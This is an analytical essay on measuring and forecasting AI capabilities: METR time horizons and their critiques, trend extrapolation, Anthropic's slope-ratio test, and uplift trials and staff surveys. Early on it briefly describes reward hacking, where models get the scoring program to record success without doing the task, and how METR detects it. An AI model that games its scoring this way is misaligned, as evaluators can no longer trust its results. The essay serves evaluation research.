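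The effect of weak capability elicitation is less visible because the model's score only falls below the trend. METR tries to prevent this by adjusting the tools on separate practice tasks before the main test, and afterward it checks whether the model had enough budget. According to its *Notes*, METR also measured horizons in February using Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI offer their customers.

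The scores can also be too high, because a model sometimes gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches the runs for signs of it using language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people review the suspicious runs before METR changes any scores.

Contamination means that a model saw the tasks or their solutions during training. A contaminated model should do better on public tasks than on private tasks that take humans equally long. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* examines HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks. About a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. Witkin traced 35 of the task families that METR used and found public solutions for 11. For another 10, only the tasks were public. An evaluator can refit the curve without the suspect tasks, or keep tasks private from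 the start. METR runs open models on its private tasks only through providers that retain no data. If newer models have learned more of the public solutions, contamination might make the trend steeper as well as raise its level.

The last gap in the data is models that the public sees late or never. METR asks readers not to treat its chart as a complete record. Over the summer, the chart still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, and METR added the model to its chart on 8 May, 73 days later. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about 1.6-fold in 73 days, so a public chart can be that far behind even when the developer cooperates. Outsiders can't correct for this unless developers share scores for unreleased models and say when they first used them.

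### How long the tasks really take

METR's calculation treats the human times as exact, but they are rough. About four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate.

Witkin argues that METR's human completion times are too long. METR found participants mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest person on each task. In METR's recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On real problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders. METR agrees that its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the participants know little about the project.

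Another flaw pushes the times in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who failed and makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis in November and found that counting the failures raises horizons by 28–47%. Allowing for ordinary uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error would have a far larger effect. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

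The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, as one would expect from a constant error. If every recorded time is twice the true one, every horizon doubles, but the number of doublings between two models stays the same.

An error that grows with task length would distort the measured doubling time. Suppose the recorded times are right for 4-minute tasks but four times too long for 16-hour tasks. Growth from 4 minutes to 16 hours would then look like 7.9 doublings when it was really 5.9, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months should be about 4.8 months. Witkin expects an error of this kind, because specialists would probably save the most time on long tasks. ErnestScribbler worries instead that METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks. This would make the long tasks look too short, and real progress would be faster than the chart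 suggests. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

So the time horizon is better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how capable a model is. For a threshold defined by what a model can do, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to a little over four months of progress at the current rate.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

METR assumes that the difficulty of tasks for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in October and let the relationship curve. Using results for 26 models on 228 tasks, they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises in close to a straight line elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They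 tested their version on families of tasks left out of the fit. It predicted results better than a variant of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy, though for most individual models the difference was too small to be sure of.

The correction mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, so METR's chart may be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong. The ability estimates are probably better than the corrected horizons for comparing the pace of progress in different periods, because the corrected horizons exaggerate progress across the flat stretch.

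Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line on tasks longer than those they studied. The link between human time and difficulty is also weak in some fields. For instance, METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, so a horizon would mean little there.

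### What the tasks leave out

Witkin's broader complaint is that the tasks are artificial, and METR has conceded most of the facts behind it. A program can score every task in the original suite. The tasks don't involve working with other agents, few of them penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. METR rated the tasks for messiness, and no model in its 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. METR compares its 2-hour tasks to the work a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, not the work of someone who knows the project. It also reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

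Witkin thinks METR's chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR thinks it measures one kind of work, and expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. METR has the better argument about the trend. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at different absolute levels, which would be a strange coincidence if the growth came from flaws in one set of software tasks. Witkin's doubts about using the absolute figures to predict automation are much harder to answer.

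*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure how far test results are from performance on real work. Naam converted models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published for their internal research tasks. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models available on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

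Some of this gap comes from the conversion. In November, the best *50%* horizon METR measured for any public model was 27 hours, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September was almost certainly too high. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours, which is still 27 times OpenAI's figure.

Real work also includes tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as an unclear request or missing access to data. These tasks lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible for such reasons. A model must then complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% of all tasks. For the 4-hour model in the example, the 80% horizon drops from 48 minutes to about 10, while the 50% horizon drops only to about 2 hours 40 minutes. Companies that publish internal horizons should therefore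 also report the 50% figure, and count separately the tasks that no one could have completed.

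## Extending a trend and testing whether it has changed

Test scores describe existing models, but a company that needs months to build safeguards also has to estimate when a future model will reach the threshold. The usual method is to extend the trend. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The best public models reached 27 hours in November 2026, so the horizon has to grow 6.2-fold, or about 2.6 doublings (log₂ 6.2 ≈ 2.6). At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimated, this would take about 9 months, and public models would cross the threshold around September 2027. At METR's original 2025 estimate of 7 months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, and they would cross around June 2028.

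Both forecasts start from the same 27 hours. They differ by nine months because they use different doubling times, which depend on several choices the forecaster makes.

### The choices behind a doubling time

The answer can depend heavily on how far back the data go. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for three time windows. The last column applies the revised figures to the example.

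| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks | From 27 to 167 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 17 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 11 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 8 months |

The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task suite, the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend became steeper although the models were the same. Shorter windows also make the estimate less certain because they contain fewer models. Even for the window since 2023, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time on the revised suite ran from 107 to 161 days, which gives a range of 9 to 14 months in the example.

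A short window is better if the rate of progress has really changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for such a change on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It compared the curves by fitting each one to the data up to some date, measuring how well it predicted the next six months, then moving the date forward and repeating. This penalises curves that are flexible enough to match the past but predict badly.

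Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the new rate precisely.

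WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for, but it also had little data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and maths, where a program can check the answers. A forecaster therefore has good reason to extrapolate coding ability from recent data only, but much less reason to assume that progress in other skills, such as planning biology experiments, also sped up in 2024.

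The type of curve makes little difference to short extrapolations. METR fits an exponential because it matched the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects the S-shaped logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown in the data, tiny shifts in the early points can greatly change the predicted ceiling. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours in 8.7 months, compared with 9.5 if the doubling time stayed constant. It would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in 17 months rather than 22, and would become infinite after 36 months.

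Cotra (2026) gives a reason to expect this kind of speed-up in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to split between people, but a month-long project usually divides into smaller pieces. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports a related view, that once AI has learned to plan and correct its errors over weeks, it should manage months as well. A commenter objected that junior developers who handle tasks of several weeks can't automatically run projects that last years. This seems right to me about people, but we can't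 infer from it what large teams of cheap, persistent agents could do.

Analysts also have to choose which models to count. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, partly because a developer that releases models more often can appear to progress faster when it doesn't. Its conclusions held under all four. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up was less stable. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. A threshold about one company's progress should be assessed using that company's models, but the smaller figure is a reason to check whether the company was partly catching up with its rivals.

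An extrapolation also assumes that whatever drives the trend will keep growing. Reasoning models arrived together with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. A developer that raises reinforcement learning's share of its training from 5% to 50% gets a tenfold increase that it can't repeat, since the share can't exceed 100%. Similarly, if growth in computing power accounts for half the pace of progress and that growth slows by half, the pace falls to three-quarters of what it was. The doubling time then lengthens from 3.6 to 4.8 months, and the horizon takes nearly 13 months to reach 167 hours. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes.

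### Placing a warning line

A company can use the same arithmetic to decide when to start work on its safeguards. If the safeguards take *L* months to build and the horizon doubles every *D* months, the warning line belongs at:

warning line = threshold × 2^(−*L* / *D*)

If the work takes six months and the doubling time is 3.6 months, this is 2^(−1.67), or about a third of the threshold. If the doubling time is 7 months, it is about 55% of the threshold. In the second row of the table, *L* also includes the 73 days before Mythos Preview appeared on METR's chart.

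| Time needed | Line if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Line if it doubles every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months to build safeguards | 53 hours | 92 hours |
| The same, plus 73 days before the score is known | 33 hours | 73 hours |

On the fast trend, public models at 27 hours would be only about a month away from the 33-hour line.

If the company sets the line at 92 hours and the fast trend is right, it gets about three months of warning, and the safeguards arrive three months late. If it sets the line at 53 hours and the slow trend is right, the safeguards are ready nearly six months early. If the two trends are equally likely, the lower line is the better choice when a month without safeguards does more than about twice as much harm as a month of having them too early. Catastrophic risks seem to meet this condition easily.

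The measured horizon is also uncertain. Given the error in human completion times that ErnestScribbler considered, the true horizon could be 62 hours instead of 27, which is already past the 53-hour line.

### The slope ratio

All this assumes that the doubling time stays the same. In April 2026, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a test for whether its rate of progress had changed. The test uses the AECI:

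1. Keep only the models that set a new record on the index when they appeared.
2. Pick one of them as the breakpoint.
3. Fit one straight line to the scores before the breakpoint and another to the scores after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one to get the *slope ratio*.

Anthropic compared the slopes before and after three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slope was almost the same in both cases, so nearly all the difference between the ratios comes from the later slope, which Anthropic estimated from only two or three models. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so with only two models it is impossible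 to tell a change of rate from one unusual model.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days later, fits a line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months ahead of the trend (5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years). Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above the line, within the error bars.

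A five-month jump can produce a high slope ratio even if the underlying rate never changes. In that case, if the model at the breakpoint was on the old line, the ratio *m* months after the breakpoint is about 1 + 5.1 / *m*. It is 3.6 after two months, 1.9 after six and 1.4 after a year. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6, so the jump alone should produce a ratio far above 2.

### Jump, trend break or artefact

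Several explanations for the April result were plausible at the time. Anthropic might have made a one-time jump by training an unusually large model. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large, and a company can't keep increasing size at that rate. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* also attributes the jump to size. Anthropic might also have been catching up, since outsiders who converted its scores to Epoch AI's public scale found Mythos Preview close to the industry-wide trend.

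A trend break would mean that progress had become faster and would stay faster, perhaps because AI was now speeding up the research. Todd thought this less likely than a large training run or a fluke, and Anthropic attributed the gains to human research.

The jump could also have been a measurement artefact. Most of the benchmarks in the AECI were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them helped determine its score. Anthropic estimated its error bars by recomputing the index 100 times, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the result depends on which existing benchmarks are included, but not how it would change if harder ones were added. Anthropic named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty.

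Todd also reports a suspicion that Anthropic set its scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. This error would affect comparisons with Epoch AI's scores but not the slope ratio, which is the same in any units.

The explanations predict different scores for later record-setting models. In this table, the trend break doubles the old rate from Mythos Preview onward.

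| Explanation | Points above the old line after 2 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single jump | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Jump, then a doubled rate | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.4 |
| Artefact | Falls towards zero as harder benchmarks are added | Same | Same |

The first new evidence was Opus 4.7's score, which suggests that Anthropic's methods for models of the usual size had not suddenly improved. That supports the explanation based on size. But Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for only seven weeks when it released Opus 4.7, so the score is weak evidence of how much Mythos Preview would speed up later work. The next model, Opus 4.8, scored between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. Neither model affects the slope ratio, because neither set a record. A test that counts only records will therefore miss some of the evidence that a jump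 was a one-off.

Mythos 5, released in June, set a record. Anthropic reported that it was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been, and concluded that progress was continuing at a roughly constant rate. We would expect this result if there had been a single jump. However, two months after Mythos Preview, the scores expected from a single jump and from a doubled rate differ by only 2.3 points, and the error bars on these scores are wide, so Anthropic had too little data to rule out a trend break.

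By November, the data included Anthropic's newest internal models, which did not fit a single jump at Mythos. Mowshowitz reports that including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. So there was probably both a jump and a trend break, as there had been with reasoning models in 2024. A slope ratio calculated in April could not have distinguished the two.

### Capabilities that arrive off trend

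*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the research group AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends for sudden jumps and found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate in a single step. One was the first nuclear weapon, which made such a jump in explosive energy per unit of weight. AI Impacts picked trends in which a jump seemed likely, so jumps this large are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

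These figures are hard to apply to AI because they measure a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. When a trend has barely moved for centuries, a modest improvement can count as a hundred years. AI horizons grow about tenfold a year, so even a model with ten times the horizon of its predecessor would be only one year ahead. But for a company building safeguards, a jump of a few months can still cause trouble.

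In a recent example from cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can develop exploits (working attacks on software weaknesses). Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The two models had looked nearly equal in some early comparisons, partly because those used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because several of the benchmarks were close to saturation. Many of the tests came from outside Anthropic, so the result is evidence that the April jump was not just an artefact of Anthropic's own benchmarks.

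The evidence for a jump in *finding* weaknesses is much less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos Preview, it found one low-severity vulnerability. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities.

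A jump uses up the time that a warning line is meant to provide. If safeguards take six months, a model that arrives five months early leaves one month, and one that arrives seven months early leaves none. A company could add seven months to *L*, but on the fast trend this lowers the line for a 167-hour threshold to about 14 hours, which public models have already passed. Holding back a model that arrives too early may be more practical. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, releasing it only to selected partners, although the company's policy did not require this. Holding back a release works less well for automated research, where the danger comes partly from the company's own use of the model.

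### Extrapolations that missed

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra allowed for faster recent growth and gave a median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. A few weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and the model solved at least once 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

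METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but the two aren't directly comparable because METR had changed its tasks. If horizons grew tenfold in a year, the best model of November 2025, Opus 4.5, would have had a horizon of about 2.7 hours on the new tasks. Its horizon on the old tasks was 5.3 hours, about twice as long. If that difference still applies, 27 hours on the new tasks is equivalent to roughly 50 on the old ones. By this rough conversion, the January forecast was too low and the March forecast was on course to be too high. METR's trend since 2024 would also have been too high, predicting about 93 hours for November, while its trend since 2023 would have predicted 37.

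Extending the jump itself would have produced the largest error. At the steepest slope in the Mythos Preview card, 67.4 points a year, the AECI would have risen by more than 11 points in the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic described the actual gain as modest.

Gains in practical work have also come later than some forecasts implied. Naam found that the 80% horizons in the AI 2027 scenario were more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google reported for their internal research tasks. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than in either the scenario or an extension of METR's chart. A constant gap between tests and real work would not explain this slower growth. Four months is a short record, but a company whose threshold concerns real research should start tracking horizons on its own research tasks, because the benchmark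 trend may give the wrong date for reaching that threshold.

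## Measuring what AI does for the people who use it

Time horizons and index scores measure what a model does when it works alone. Several thresholds concern what people can do with its help, such as whether someone with a science degree could make a weapon, or how fast a company's researchers could build the next model. *Uplift* is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it.

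A model's test score doesn't determine uplift, because uplift also depends on the person using the model. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to fix a bug by hand. Asking a model takes 5 minutes, checking its answer takes 10, and the answer is right half the time. When it is wrong, the programmer fixes the bug by hand. The average time with the model is 5 + 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes, a quarter less than by hand. If checking takes 30 minutes instead, the average is 65 minutes, and the same model with the same 50% score slows the programmer down.

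Randomised trials are the best way to measure uplift. Participants are randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so a large difference between the groups is hard to explain by anything other than AI. Records of usage and output are the next best evidence. They cover far more people but don't show what those people would have produced without AI. Staff can be asked to estimate that in surveys, which may be the only evidence about an unreleased model, but their answers are guesses. Anecdotes are the weakest evidence because people mostly pass on successes, though a single well-documented case can prove that a model is able to do something. Better evidence tends to take longer to collect, so a company judging a new model often has only the weaker kinds.

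### Trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. They worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Fixing the tasks in advance matters because AI can lead people to write longer code or split one job into several, which raises the usual counts of output without any real gain.

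Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts also wrongly predicted a saving, which economists put at 39% and machine learning specialists at 38%.

The measured slowdown is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on projects with unusually strict standards, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The programmers' misjudgment is more worrying for anyone who relies on surveys today, because they were experienced people judging their own work and were wrong about whether AI helped.

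In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others from joining.

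A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if participants keep even a few tasks out of it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, but the programmer keeps those three out of the trial. The trial then measures a 5% saving, although AI would cut the total time for all ten tasks from 100 hours to 72.5, a 27.5% saving.

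*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this explanation. The time saving was 6% overall but 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The missing tasks were probably more like these, but the data don't show how much time AI would have saved on them.

It has also become harder to tell how long each task takes, because programmers now start an AI agent on one task and do something else while it runs. Some left tasks unfinished when the coin flip required them to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls the method unreliable but still concludes that recent models speed programmers up.

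METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. Programmers then couldn't hold back only the tasks that AI suits, but even more of them might refuse to take part. This kind of trial gets harder to run as AI becomes more useful, so a company shouldn't count on having one when its models approach a research threshold.

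### Novices in a biology laboratory

Refusals are less of a problem in trials for weapons thresholds, because people who have never worked in a laboratory aren't used to having AI there. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, without protocols, and had to find out which materials they needed.

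Of the 153 participants, 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' usual filters against dangerous requests removed. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

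Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

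The secondary results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it uses much more of the data.

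The trial is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models didn't triple a novice's chance of success on a typical laboratory task, but it can't rule out a doubling. It also can't rule out a larger effect with later models, users with more training, or software built for laboratory work. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

How long this result stays valid depends on why AI helped so little. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that newer models may have largely fixed. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it, and that limit on AI's usefulness might last longer. Many participants also used AI poorly or not at all, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.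 However, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have changed much.

Companies also run smaller trials on paper. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes one in which PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Experts using Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 5.6 for an earlier group using Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the earlier group had four, so the newer model may not have been worse. Differences between trials can easily hide a difference between models, so companies comparing models should keep the conditions the same.

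After consulting experts, Anthropic had also lowered its threshold for an important warning sign from an average below 4.5 errors, used in earlier rounds, to one below 1.8. The change made no difference here because the average of 6.6 errors is above both thresholds. But it makes dangerous capabilities easier to rule out in a future model, so outsiders should ask for the results under both thresholds.

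### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

For automated research, Anthropic had no comparable trial and relied mainly on its survey of 16 technical staff about Opus 4.6. Anthropic asked them whether three months of work on the model's tools and surrounding software could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher.

Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It had reason to follow up because several of them had given answers elsewhere that didn't fit, such as that the model couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the revised result as 0 out of 16.

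This count was wrong. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* discloses that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had judged that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response as a no. Fifteen people actually put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

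METR's most damaging objection concerns the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 1%. If a missed crossing is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, a company should act once the chance reaches 10%. Anthropic couldn't tell from sixteen honest answers of "unlikely" whether the chance was above or below 10%.

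The wording may also have pushed staff towards answering "unlikely". The survey's title referred to the safety level at stake, and staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks this could have led staff to understate what the model could do.

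The follow-ups could bias the result even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose three people wrongly answered "likely" and three others wrongly answered "unlikely". If a company contacts only those who gave high answers, it corrects the first three errors and leaves the others. METR saw summaries of the conversations, found no sign of strong pressure, and rated this a minor issue. Anthropic could have avoided it by also contacting some of the eleven.

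METR also considered the sample too small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all answered no, up to about 17% of all staff could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 130 people, the limit would be about 2%. But a larger sample doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake. Given what had happened in its own trial, METR doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their work. It especially doubted that they could judge how much a model they had barely used would improve with better tools.

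METR also points out that a survey about replacing researchers could miss a case in which AI speeds up progress enormously while people still choose the research directions.

METR proposed letting staff give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "<1%". It also asked for neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of what access participants had to the model and how long they had it. Besides surveys, it suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficient the company's training methods are becoming.

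METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its own tests and the model's months in public use. It also found meaningful evidence in what Anthropic had shown it privately, which included examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used the model. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original risk report. The survey mattered most when Anthropic released the model, because Anthropic didn't yet have those months of public use to check it against.

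For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic didn't follow up with them this time, though it suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had. At most five of 18 gave a high answer, compared with five of 16 for Opus 4.6 before any follow-up. The share didn't rise, which is surprising because Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. The samples are too small to prove much, but perhaps staff raise their idea of what an entry-level researcher does as the models improve. If so, the survey might not show when a model becomes able to replace one.

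Anthropic based its determination for Mythos Preview mainly on daily experience with the model. In the first weeks, staff credited it with several major independent research contributions. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that either the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. This is a good reason to distrust early anecdotes. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had focused on the positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that staff hadn't noticed.

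### Self-reports and output records

Anthropic's staff also estimate how much AI increases their productivity. In an early survey, engineers and researchers reported a 50% gain. The 16 people in the Opus 4.6 survey gave a median of 100%, or twice the output, with answers from 30% to 700%. In March 2026, 130 research staff polled about Mythos Preview gave a median of about four times the output they would have had without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

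Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly outside the AI companies, about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. It defined speed as how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value as how much more useful the person's work had become. The median reported gain was three times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

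The gain in speed differs from the gain in value mainly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems that, by one engineer's estimate, would have taken a person four years. That is a huge gain in speed, but Anthropic says such work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the fixes were probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

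Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and keen users of AI may have been more likely to reply.

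Output records avoid the problem of perception but need just as much interpretation. The best-known figure is the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer at Anthropic. Thomas Kwa of METR used it to estimate how much more research the company's staff produce, though others at METR disagree with the result. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, if coding made up a share *β* of the work before AI, and code output has grown *M*-fold, then:

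uplift = *M*^*β*

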